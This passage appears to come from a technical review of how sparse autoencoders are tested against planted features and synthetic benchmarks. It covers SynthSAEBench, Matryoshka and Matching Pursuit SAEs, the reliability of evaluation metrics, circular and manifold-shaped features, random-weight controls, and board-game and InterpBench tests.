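Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves training less room to find other descriptions of the data. The limit does not match the generator, because the true number of active features varies with a standard deviation of about 4.5. BatchTopK allows for this variation and still failed, so a closer match between method and generator does not guarantee a better result. TopK's success also shows that the equal-rate data contained enough information to find the directions, so the other three methods did not fail for lack of information.

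When features fired at unequal rates, all four SAEs explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the activations. The uneven rates help to explain how they did this with so few correct features. The most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all firings, and the most common 43 per cent account for almost 99 per cent. The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common features, so they had the right directions for much of what was active, but a researcher looking for a rare feature would be unlikely to find it.

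A rule of thumb from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, helps to compare the difficulty of these tasks. If k of N features are active and their directions are known, the number of dimensions needed to identify them grows in proportion to

k ln(N/k)

The constant of proportionality depends on the method and the accuracy required, so the rule gives relative difficulty rather than a sharp limit. The last column of the table gives the typical interference from other active features, as a percentage of an average feature's strength.

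| Data | N | k | Dimensions | k ln(N/k) | Ratio to dimensions | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture, 2022 | 512 | 5 | 256 | 23.1 | 0.09 | 16% |
| SynthSAEBench | 16,384 | 34 | 768 | 210.0 | 0.27 | 21% |
| Plascencia | 256 | 8 | 64 | 27.7 | 0.43 | 36% |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 20 | 100 | 101.5 | 1.02 | about 50% |

Korznikov and colleagues' data are by far the hardest by both measures. They planted 32 times as many features as dimensions because SAEs for language models often have that many latents per dimension. But difficulty also depends on how many features are active. Their SAEs for Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 latents for 2,304 dimensions, with 80 to 320 active. If the model's features matched those numbers, the ratio would be between 0.24 and 0.76.

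This weakens their argument that a more realistic generator would only make the task harder. SynthSAEBench adds correlations and a hierarchy, yet it is easier by both measures. An SAE that fails on the 100-dimensional data might therefore do better on a language model, at least with respect to interference.

### Why Matryoshka SAEs lead on one benchmark and fail on the other

One explanation is that the generators differ. A Matryoshka SAE's first latents are supposed to learn general features, and SynthSAEBench has such features at the roots of its trees. When features are independent and all fire equally often, none is more general than the others. The first 128 latents then have to reconstruct activations built from 3,200 equally common features, which probably pushes them towards mixtures of features.

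The benchmark's settings may also have helped the Matryoshka SAEs. SynthSAEBench has 128 roots, 512 children and 2,048 grandchildren, and the Matryoshka SAEs had to reconstruct the activations with their first 128, 512 and 2,048 latents. The smallest group therefore had one latent for each root, and the roots are the most common features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs still led when the hierarchy was deeper and each parent had two children. The larger groups then no longer matched the hierarchy, but there were still 128 roots. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test a version without a hierarchy.

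But the generators can't be the whole explanation, because Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four types of SAE on SynthSAEBench, and Matryoshka again came last. The scores below are mean max cosine similarities, the measure Conjecture used.

| SAE | k = 20 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

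The two teams thus ranked Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs in opposite orders on data from the same generator. Training may account for some of the difference. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that many latents in their Matryoshka SAEs became almost inactive at low L0, and added a training term for each nested group to revive them.

The SAEs may also have differed in width. A latent equally close to four perpendicular directions has a cosine of at most 0.5 with each, so 4,096 latents could average only about 0.5 over 16,384 nearly perpendicular features. TopK averaged 0.825, so either its SAE was wider or the average covered fewer features. Neither ranking can be attributed to the architectures alone until someone trains all the types at the same width and with equal care.

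### Can the failure clear the linear hypothesis?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that their results show SAEs are limited by their architectures and training, not by the linear representation hypothesis, since the hypothesis holds exactly in their data. When SAEs do badly on a language model, people sometimes reply that its features may not be fixed directions, but that can't explain failures on this data.

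But an SAE with 4,096 latents cannot give each of 16,384 features its own direction. The generator and the decoder share a formula, yet the decoder has too few terms, which is a form of model error. Training then has a reason to blend features. Suppose a latent fires exactly when a parent feature is active, and the parent always appears with one of four equally common children that have no latents of their own. If all strengths are equal and all directions perpendicular, the latent direction with the smallest average reconstruction error is proportional to

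d_parent + ¼(d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄)

Its cosine with the parent's direction is only 0.89, even though the latent fires at exactly the right times.

The blog post *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, also by Chanin, helps to show the size of this effect. In a reply to a comment, Chanin describes training a decoder with 4,096 directions on the true feature strengths, as if the encoder were perfect. The decoder reached an MCC of only about 0.87, compared with 0.78 for the best SAE in the original benchmark. More than half of that SAE's shortfall from a perfect score would therefore have remained with a perfect encoder. A decoder of this width could achieve a perfect MCC by containing 4,096 of the planted directions, but minimising the reconstruction error does not lead to that solution.

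Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that SAEs for language models are always narrower than the true number of features, and are known to blend features. They regard imperfect recovery at this width as "the target problem", not a confound. That is a good reason to keep the SAEs narrow, but SAEs may also fail on a language model for other reasons. The benchmark shows that SAEs can fail when the linear hypothesis is true. If it is false for some real features, that may also cause SAEs to fail on them.

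The equal-rate experiment of Korznikov and colleagues is stronger evidence that SAEs themselves can be at fault, because three of the four types of SAE recovered almost nothing even though each feature could have its own latent. But it doesn't show how well the hypothesis describes a language model either.

### Better reconstruction with worse features

Costa and colleagues introduced Matching Pursuit SAEs in 2025 with hierarchical data in mind. The encoder of an ordinary SAE measures all the latents at once. A Matching Pursuit SAE has no separate encoder and instead repeats the following steps k times:

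1. Find the decoder direction with the largest projection onto what remains of the activation.
2. Add that projection to the latent's strength.
3. Subtract the latent's contribution from the remainder.

This could help with nested features, since subtracting a parent first may make its child easier to detect. But the method never removes a latent that it chose by mistake. Suppose the dictionary contains the correct directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), and only the first two features are active, each with strength 1. The activation is then (1, 1). Its projection is 1 onto each active direction but 1.4 onto the inactive one, so the method selects the inactive feature first. The remainder is (−0.12, 0.16), so it next selects the second feature, with a strength of 0.16 instead of 1. These two selections account for 99.3 per cent of the activation's squared length, even though one feature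 is inactive and the other's strength is far too low.

On SynthSAEBench, Matching Pursuit SAEs had the highest explained variance but poor MCC and F1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256 while keeping the number of features the same, which increases the overlap between features. Explained variance fell for every other type of SAE but rose for Matching Pursuit SAEs, even as their MCC and F1 fell. The researchers conclude that Matching Pursuit exploits chance overlaps to reduce reconstruction error.

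By a rough calculation, if a vector is unrelated to any of 4,096 random directions, the best of those directions still accounts for about 0.9 per cent of its squared length in 1,536 dimensions and 5 per cent in 256. A search that makes 25 such choices can therefore explain a good deal of an activation without identifying its features, especially in fewer dimensions.

The results on language models were similar. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite earlier experiments by Chanin in which Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed activations very well but scored poorly on SAEBench. With planted features, researchers can vary the overlap and measure recovery separately from reconstruction, which here gives a likely explanation that experiments on the language model could not.

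### Methods developed with the benchmark

Better inference does not have to make recovery worse. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) proposes BeFOND, which also works without an encoder. BeFOND gives each latent a probability of being active, which falls if an overlapping latent already accounts for part of the activation. It revises all the probabilities over several steps, so unlike Matching Pursuit, it can reverse an early mistake.

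BeFOND also rescales the updates to the learned directions, to compensate for some features being active less often than others. In ordinary gradient training, a feature active in one out of 1,000 vectors contributes, on average, a hundredth as much to the updates as one active in one out of 10.

With 4,096 latents, BeFOND had the highest MCC at every level of overlap, and its lead over ordinary SAEs grew as the overlap increased. When Vafaii and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents, one for each planted feature, BeFOND beat all the other methods on MCC, on F1, and on F1 for the rarest quarter of the features. The other methods must therefore have recovered the features imperfectly even with enough latents, which supports the view that width is not the only problem.

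BeFOND assumes that latents are either on or off, with no adjustable strengths. This assumption fits SynthSAEBench unusually well, because the strength of a feature there typically varies by only a little over a tenth of its average, apart from the scaling of child features by their parents. Data with more variable strengths would be a stricter test.

Results on Gemma-2-2B make it less likely that this match explains all of BeFOND's advantage. With 524,288 latents, BeFOND scored 0.827 on RAVEL, which tests whether researchers can use latents to change one fact in a model's answers without changing others. BatchTopK scored 0.748 with the same amount of training data. Classifiers limited to one latent detected concepts with an accuracy of 0.789 using BeFOND and 0.774 using a Matryoshka SAE. Chanin co-authored both the benchmark and this paper, but the language-model tests don't use the benchmark's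 generator.

A second attempt has not yet carried over in this way. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, Chanin told Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to improve scores on SynthSAEBench and let it run experiments largely by itself. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day, matching the supervised probes, while MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. One change was an extra step in which the encoder corrects its first estimate, an idea Claude found in a 2010 paper. With more than three such corrections, explained variance rose but the latents tracked the planted features less well, much as with Matching Pursuit. A commenter reported that another group of Claude agents had reached an F1 of 0.989 with a different method.

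Chanin suspects that some of the gain comes from fitting this generator too closely. On language models, the correction step seemed to break the SAE at the setting that had worked best on the benchmark, and at gentler settings any effect was hard to distinguish from noise. Lionheart warned about similar tuning towards a known answer in impedance tomography. An automated search makes the problem worse because it can try far more settings than a person would. Chanin planned to use a collection of generators with different properties next.

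### Checking evaluation metrics against planted features

Planted features can also test the evaluations that researchers use on language models. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, did this for three kinds of SAEBench metric:

- Sparse probing selects a few latents and trains a classifier on them to detect a concept. High accuracy suggests that a few latents capture the concept.
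- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents that matter most for detecting one class, such as a profession, and checks whether the detection of that class suffers more than that of similar classes.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned a misleading association, for example between profession and gender. It removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

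Chanin built artificial versions of these tasks from SynthSAEBench features and applied them to 35 SAEs of the five types. The table shows Spearman correlations between each metric and the two measures of true quality. A correlation of 1 means the metric ranks the SAEs in the same order as the true measure, and −1 means the reverse order. The "learnable" features are the 4,096 most common ones, which the SAEs were presumed to have learned.

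| Metric | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one learnable feature, 1 latent | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing, one learnable feature, 16 latents | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combined learnable features, 16 latents | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | +0.65 | +0.41 |
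| SCR, 500 latents removed | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing tracked MCC reasonably well but could not distinguish between the better SAEs. With 16 latents and a single feature, nearly every trained SAE had accuracy above 0.99, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

TPP at its standard setting of 10 latents was unrelated to MCC and tended to give lower scores to SAEs with higher F1. Oddly, its correlation with MCC was higher, at +0.42, when the task used rarer features that the SAEs were not expected to have learned.

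SCR looked acceptable when 10 latents were removed, but it ranked an ideal SAE, which Chanin built from the true directions and strengths, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When more latents were removed, it tended to score worse SAEs higher. Its correlation with MCC ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 across three variants of the generator. That range is weaker evidence than it looks, because each variant had only five trained SAEs, and the correlation between two unrelated rankings of five items has a standard deviation of 0.5.

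Using SynthSAEBench to judge SAEBench is somewhat circular. Part of the evidence that SynthSAEBench resembles language models was that it ranked Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs much as SAEBench does. If some SAEBench metrics are unreliable, that agreement is weaker evidence.

Evidence from SAEs trained on a real language model also counts against TPP and SCR. Chanin trained four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and evaluated them repeatedly during training. With 500 latents removed, TPP and SCR scores declined as training went on, although the SAEs' reconstructions improved. At its standard setting, SCR also declined for two of the four SAEs. Chanin recommends against using either metric.

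Two metrics, automated interpretation and RAVEL, could not be compared with the planted truth. In automated interpretation, one language model describes what activates a latent, and another uses the description to predict which new texts will activate it. The planted features have no meaning and come with no text. RAVEL requires a language model whose answers change when researchers edit its activations, but SynthSAEBench produces activations without any model that uses them.

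Chanin could still check how these metrics respond to deliberate damage in an SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B. When he shuffled the decoder's directions among the latents, the RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. The automated interpretation score stayed at 0.790 because it depends only on when the latents fire, so it could not be used to tell whether an SAE had learned the right directions.

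## How language-model activations differ from planted mixtures

In SynthSAEBench and the simpler data of Korznikov and colleagues, every activation is a sum of fixed directions, which is also what an SAE's decoder computes. A language model's activations result from training on text, and nobody knows how well the same formula describes them. A CT researcher can estimate model error by comparing a coarse grid with a fine one, but nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare against, so researchers look for patterns in real activations that a sparse mixture would not produce.

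The formula alone is hard to refute, because any activation can be written as a sum of some set of directions. The assumptions that come with it are easier to test: only a few features are active at once, each has a single direction, and features combine without changing one another.

Some differences between planted and real activations violate none of these. The generator in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) plants 100 features in 50 dimensions and adds the same number to one coordinate of every vector. This offset ranges from about one to 50 times the spread of the data. It may make training harder, but an SAE can absorb it in its own constant offset. Similarly, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave their activations the same average length, 28, as those in one layer of Pythia-160m, a small language model, but vectors of the same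 length can have a completely different structure.

### Features that form a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, with Sunday next to Monday, rather than representing them with seven unrelated directions. The months also form a circle, and the years of the 20th century do too in GPT-2.

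A position on a circle takes two numbers, the cosine and sine of an angle, which can't vary independently because fixing the cosine leaves at most two possible values for the sine. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation of the axes splits it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. A location on a map, by contrast, might split into latitude and longitude.

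An SAE can reconstruct a circle without error. If it has four latents, pointing right, left, up and down, any point on the circle is a weighted sum of two neighbouring latents, and the L1 penalty averages 1.27 times the radius. With twelve evenly spaced latents, each point still needs only two neighbours, and the average penalty drops to 1.02 times the radius. The penalty therefore favours spreading many latents around the circle. But someone who examines those latents one by one will find a dozen separate features where the network has a single two-dimensional one.

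Engels and colleagues used this tendency to search for such features. They grouped latents with similar directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and measured how close each reconstruction was to being irreducible. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th.

A circle in an SAE's reconstructions might be an artefact of the SAE, so the researchers also tested whether language models use it. They asked the models questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days correctly, and 125 of 144 about months. Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right. The researchers then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as substituting the whole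 activation from a prompt about the other day. In one layer of Mistral, a plane derived from the SAE's latents worked nearly as well as one fitted to labelled days. Mistral also placed "very late on Monday" closer to Tuesday than it placed "Monday".

This is good evidence that some features need two dimensions, but it isn't good evidence that many do. Engels and colleagues found few that they could interpret, and don't know whether such features are rare or their method missed them. GPT-2 has the circles but answers the questions no better than chance, so a circle in the activations doesn't guarantee that the model can calculate with it. The circles lie in planes and add to the rest of the activation, so they contradict the assumption of one direction per feature but not the assumption that features add up.

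### Planting circles, spheres and tori

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, extend this idea to other shapes. They replace each fixed direction in the usual formula with a manifold, a smooth shape such as a curve or surface:

x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

Here mᵢ is a position on shape i, for example a particular temperature or colour, and fᵢ maps that position into the activation space. Only a few shapes contribute to each activation. If every shape is a straight ray from the origin, this becomes the usual sum of directions.

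The researchers first looked for such shapes in Llama 3.1 8B by varying one quantity at a time in a fixed sentence. Ages, temperatures, days and colours all produced smooth curves or surfaces. This is weak evidence on its own, because activations that change gradually with a single quantity will trace a curve in almost any representation. A second, more convincing experiment moved activations step by step from the average for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, and found that the model's answers changed smoothly too.

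For their synthetic test, they planted 48 shapes in 128 dimensions: six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. They added points from a few shapes at a time, with some noise, and trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on the sums. The SAEs represented the shapes in three ways, depending on how many latents could be active:

- In capture, a small fixed group of latents describes the whole shape.
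- In shattering, different latents cover different parts of it.
- In dilution, many overlapping latents are active at each point, and no small group is enough.

Capture worked best with about four active latents. With fewer, the shapes shattered, and with many more, they became diluted.

The researchers then trained five SAE designs on Llama's activations and kept only those that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. For each known shape, they added latents one at a time, choosing the most useful each time. The fit kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the shape occupies, as expected under dilution. For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that responded to the final digit, and so were active every tenth year, and others that responded to the decade.

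The planted shapes break the SAE's assumption of one direction per feature, so testing the SAE on them avoids the usual inverse crime. Bhalla and colleagues also propose a method for finding which latents belong to the same shape, based on which ones tend to be active together or exclude each other. The method recovered the planted shapes well, but its test comes close to an inverse crime because the data were made by adding separate shapes together, exactly as the researchers' formula assumes.

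Bhalla and colleagues' check on Llama is more independent but small. It used three latents for each of three concepts, and grouping them by joint activity separated the concepts more clearly than grouping them by direction, as Engels and colleagues had done. Bhalla and colleagues say they don't claim that real networks follow their formula.

If real features have such shapes, some earlier failures of SAEs look less serious. For example, two SAEs trained on the same activations often learn different latents. Bhalla and colleagues point out that both could be right, because many equally good sets of short pieces can cover the same curve.

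### The shape each design assumes

An SAE's encoder, which determines when each latent is active, adds further assumptions. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives them for several designs. In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, a latent is active when a weighted sum of the coordinates exceeds a threshold, so it responds to everything on one side of a flat boundary. If three concepts form clusters at 1, 2 and 3 along a line, a latent can single out the first or the last but not the middle one.

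In a TopK SAE, whether a latent is active depends on the other latents, so the region where it is active can have a more complicated shape. Hindupur and colleagues show that this design suits concepts that differ in angle. TopK also activates the same number of latents for every input, which amounts to assuming that all concepts have the same number of dimensions.

They tested both predictions on artificial clusters. In the first data set, which was two-dimensional, a straight line could separate some clusters from the rest but not others. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 on separable clusters but never exceeded 0.5 on inseparable ones. A latent scores 0.5 if it fires on every example in its cluster and also on two other, equally common clusters.

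The second data set had five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, which varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. TopK SAEs explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. For the six-dimensional cluster, this took k = 8. The other SAE designs used more latents for clusters with more dimensions and mostly explained over 80 per cent of the variance.

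Hindupur and colleagues also designed SpaDE, whose latents respond to the distance from a learned point rather than to a weighted sum. It reached an F1 of 1 on both kinds of cluster. This is expected because SpaDE assumes that distance separates concepts, which is true of compact, well-separated clusters. The artificial data are as favourable to SpaDE as sums of directions are to an ordinary SAE. Each point also belongs to only one cluster, whereas a language model has to represent many concepts at once.

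Two tests on trained networks provide some independent support. One used a small transformer trained on sentences from an artificial grammar. Some SpaDE latents matched parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. The other used an image model and ten classes of photographs, and SpaDE's latents again matched single classes best. But parts of speech and photo classes are mutually exclusive too, so the tests still favour a method that looks for separate clusters. The paper acknowledges this restriction and doesn't present SpaDE as the best design for every purpose.

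### When an adjective removes a noun's latents

If features combine freely, the activation for "yellow shovel" should contain whatever "shovel" contains, plus something for "yellow". Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this on planted and real activations in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. In their artificial data, which had 70 features, the latents active for a pair of features in sufficiently wide SAEs were nearly the union of those active for each feature alone.

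In the test on language models, they put each of 200 nouns into a short sentence, added up to five adjectives in front of it, and recorded which latents were active at the noun. Adding adjectives typically deactivated between 20 and 60 per cent of the latents that were active for the bare noun, and the loss grew with the number of adjectives. The pattern was similar in models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

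One possible cause of the lost latents is absorption, in which a latent for a specific concept replaces the one for a general concept. But Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to reduce absorption, lost latents in much the same way. Bolik and colleagues also think interference between overlapping directions is too weak to explain the losses. In the middle layers, about 60 per cent of the lost latents had been active in an earlier layer or elsewhere in the phrase, so the model may already have used the information.

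Some of the losses may be legitimate. For example, a latent that responds to a noun directly after "a" should switch off when an adjective comes between them. The experiment also measures the model only through SAEs, so it can't separate the model's behaviour from faults in the SAEs. It still shows that a property that holds almost perfectly on planted data fails on real activations.

### Activations assembled from latents

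Another way to test the formula is to generate activations with a trained SAE. If activations are just collections of independent features, a random selection of latents with realistic strengths should produce an activation that affects the language model as a real one does. This resembles a posterior predictive check, except that it uses the language model's response to compare generated activations with real ones.

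In an early test, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, took a real activation near the start of the network, moved it towards a target in 100 small steps, and measured how much the final layer changed. The final layer usually changes little at first and then shifts abruptly. The shift comes after about 41 steps on average when the target is another real activation, and after about 52 when it is a random point with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

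They built synthetic targets in three ways, always keeping the strengths of the real activation's latents. The first used latents chosen at random. The second replaced each latent with one that fires about equally often. The third, "structured" version also imitated the angles between the strongest latent and the others. The table gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the distribution of shifts for each kind of synthetic target and the distribution for real targets. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

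| Target | Steps of fixed length | Steps as a fraction of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Structured latents | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Latents of similar frequency | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Latents chosen at random | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Random point | 0.45 | 0.62 |

The first column suggests that the angles between latents matter a lot, and the paper concludes that real activations are more than a "bag of SAE latents". The second column weakens this argument. The structured targets were closer to the starting point, so fixed-length steps reached them sooner. When every path was covered in 100 steps regardless of its length, randomly chosen latents matched real activations slightly better than structured ones did.

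A separate experiment supports the conclusion more clearly. Real activations sit on plateaus, regions where moving the activation slightly in a random direction hardly affects the final layer. All the synthetic activations had less pronounced plateaus, and the plateaus around the structured synthetic activations looked similar to those around random points.

Even this doesn't refute the linear formula, since the SAE may have learned the wrong directions. The synthetic activations also combined latents that might never occur together in text. A model might treat a mixture of French, tax law and baseball as unusual even if each had its own direction.

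One possible explanation for the plateaus is error correction, in which the network removes the small interference that superposition causes. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that networks respond differently to pushes along candidate feature directions than along comparison directions, which is consistent with this explanation. The paper also discusses two alternatives. The plateaus may reflect general robustness, or real activations may lie on a curved surface, with the network returning small deviations to it. The last explanation would not require features to have fixed directions.

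*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) examined how much activations grow in length as they pass through the layers. In most layers of the models tested, growth was modest around real activations and high in the surrounding region. Synthetic activations grew differently at first but gradually became more like real ones. A network may therefore partly correct an unrealistic activation, so a normal-looking final layer is weak evidence that the activation was realistic when the researcher inserted it.

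### Good scores on untrained networks

Many SAEs score well on real language models by the usual measures. These scores would be reassuring if an SAE could achieve them only by finding the model's learned features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is so in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using networks that had learned nothing.

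Researchers trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They scored 100 latents from each SAE by automated interpretation. A language model read a description of each latent and judged whether the words marked in other texts were ones that activated it. In many settings, latents from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones, and the SAEs' reconstruction scores were also similar. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared, and the interpretation scores fell to near chance.

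The likely reason is that text already has a sparse structure, which random weights preserve. If the input to a layer is a mixture Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z holds the strengths, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

W(Dz) = (WD)z

The strengths stay the same and only the directions change. So a latent that fires on one word can survive in a random network, and such a latent is very easy to describe. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, but Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that these could make the activations look even sparser.

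In this sense the SAEs may have correctly described the random networks. Treating the scores as evidence of something the trained network had learned would be a mistake. Heap and colleagues make the same distinction, and say they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models.

They also found that trained and random models differ in how widely each latent's activity is spread over different words. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if the latents there represent more abstract concepts. In random models, most latents still responded to only one or a few words. The description scores differed more between trained and random models when the models were smaller, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers had found a clear difference. The overlap in scores is therefore most troubling for larger models, where researchers most need the scores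 to be informative.

### SAEs with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and restricted the SAE's learning instead. In two versions, they froze either the decoder or the encoder at random directions throughout training. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could move as long as their cosine similarity with their random starting directions stayed at 0.8 or above. The main tests used Gemma-2-2B.

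In the paper's main results, these restricted SAEs score close to fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretation, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts with RAVEL. According to the paper, such scores therefore can't show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

How surprising this is depends on which version of the SAE was used. The editing score must come from the soft-frozen decoder, because SAEs with a completely frozen part scored only about 0.6. The soft-frozen version also scored 0.88 on automated interpretation. But it can still learn a good deal about the features, because its cosine limit of 0.8 allows a direction that starts at right angles to a feature to turn until its cosine similarity with the feature is 0.6. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

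Completely freezing the decoder or encoder reduced performance more than soft-freezing did. In one comparison, a fully trained SAE explained 85 per cent of the variance and the soft-frozen one 79 per cent, but this fell to 58 per cent with a frozen decoder and 60 per cent with a frozen encoder. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7 on automated interpretation.

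Sparse probing is the most worrying case. In one setting, an SAE with a completely frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as a fully trained one, and an SAE with a frozen encoder scored 0.65, where guessing would give 0.50. Probing uses only the latents' activity, which comes from the encoder, so the frozen-decoder SAE's trained encoder partly explains its score. That explanation doesn't apply to the SAE with a frozen encoder. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance.

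Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) also froze an SAE's decoder at its random starting values in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, but got a different result on a narrower task. Freezing the decoder made the SAE significantly worse at controlling GPT-2's answers. A demanding test of control can thus detect learning that other scores miss. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not a verdict against SAEs.

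### A task with known variables

Makelov and colleagues ran a different kind of test, in which researchers know what a network has to represent but didn't generate the activations with the SAE's formula. Lionheart recommends roughly this when he asks for an independent forward model.

One study examined how GPT-2 completes sentences that mention two people, such as Anna and Tom, and end with "Tom gave a book to". The correct next word is "Anna". Earlier researchers had intervened on parts of GPT-2 one at a time to work out which ones solve this task. They found that three variables matter: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of the two comes first.

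Makelov and colleagues calculated a direction for each value of each variable. For the answer "Anna", for example, they averaged the activations over all sentences with that answer and subtracted the average over all sentences. They then approximated each activation as

a ≈ average + u(single name) + u(repeated name) + u(order)

This is again a sum of directions. Makelov and colleagues note that it resembles the SAE's formula but is less flexible, because each direction always has the same strength. Unlike with planted data, they could check the formula against the network. GPT-2 could still do the task when they replaced its activations with these sums, but it did worse when they kept only what the sums left out. They could also change one name in the model's internal representation by subtracting one direction and adding another. A sparse sum therefore describes the relevant activations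 well for this task.

That made the sums a useful standard for SAEs. With each SAE, the researchers could remove one latent and add one, and they checked whether the model's answer changed as it should. SAEs of the original design did much worse than the calculated directions. TopK SAEs and gated SAEs, another newer type, came close to the calculated directions, particularly when the researchers could choose the best latents for each edit without interpreting them first.

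The SAEs still had some advantages in this comparison. The researchers trained the successful ones only on sentences of this type, and set the TopK SAEs to use three latents per activation, matching the number of variables. SAEs of the original design trained on ordinary text did even worse. The researchers also chose the variables, and admit that an SAE could represent the task in a different but equally valid way. Allowing the SAE to use any suitable latents reduces this problem, but the target of each edit still depends on the chosen variables.

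### Board positions and built-in circuits

In games, researchers know the variables without having to study the network first. They can train a transformer on written lists of chess or Othello moves without ever showing it a board. The rules determine the position after every move, so a simple program can label each activation with the state of every square. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (2024), Karvonen, Wright and colleagues compared SAE latents with these labels and with simple strategic patterns. As Heap and colleagues report, SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from models with random weights. This is another reply to the random-transformer result, because comparing latents with known board positions detected learning that description scores had missed.

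The labels come from the rules of the game, so they share nothing with the SAE's decoder. But the test treats each latent as a detector for a yes-or-no property, and people choose the properties. Makelov and colleagues warn that these may not be the concepts the network uses. In Othello, for example, researchers first labelled each square as black, white or empty, and linear classifiers did poorly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found in 2023 that linear classifiers worked well when the labels instead described discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent. An SAE that had learned the description the network uses would have looked wrong by the first set of labels.

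Board positions also differ from language in how sparse they are. Each of the 64 squares on a chessboard is empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, which gives 832 possible properties. In any position 64 of these are true, or almost 8 per cent, whereas 0.2 per cent of features are active in SynthSAEBench. Heap and colleagues add that a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the way that many words are. Results on chess, good or bad, may therefore not carry over to text.

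InterpBench, a collection of small transformers that Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues released in 2024, comes closer to planted data. They start with a simple program and choose which part of the network should hold each of its variables. During training, they swap the activations of one such part between two inputs, and penalise the network unless its answer changes as the program's would if the corresponding variable were swapped. They also train the parts outside the chosen circuit to have no effect on the answer. Training finds the weights, so the designers don't determine how each part represents its variable, just as experimenters controlled the overall history of the laboratory viruses but not every detail.

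InterpBench provides the known location of each variable in the network but not its direction in the activation space, so it mainly suits methods that search for circuits, the connected parts of a network that carry out a task. Many of these methods swap activations and observe the output, the same operation that defined the circuit during training. Circuits may be harder to locate with these methods in an ordinary language model, where nothing in training forces each variable into one part or keeps the other parts from contributing.
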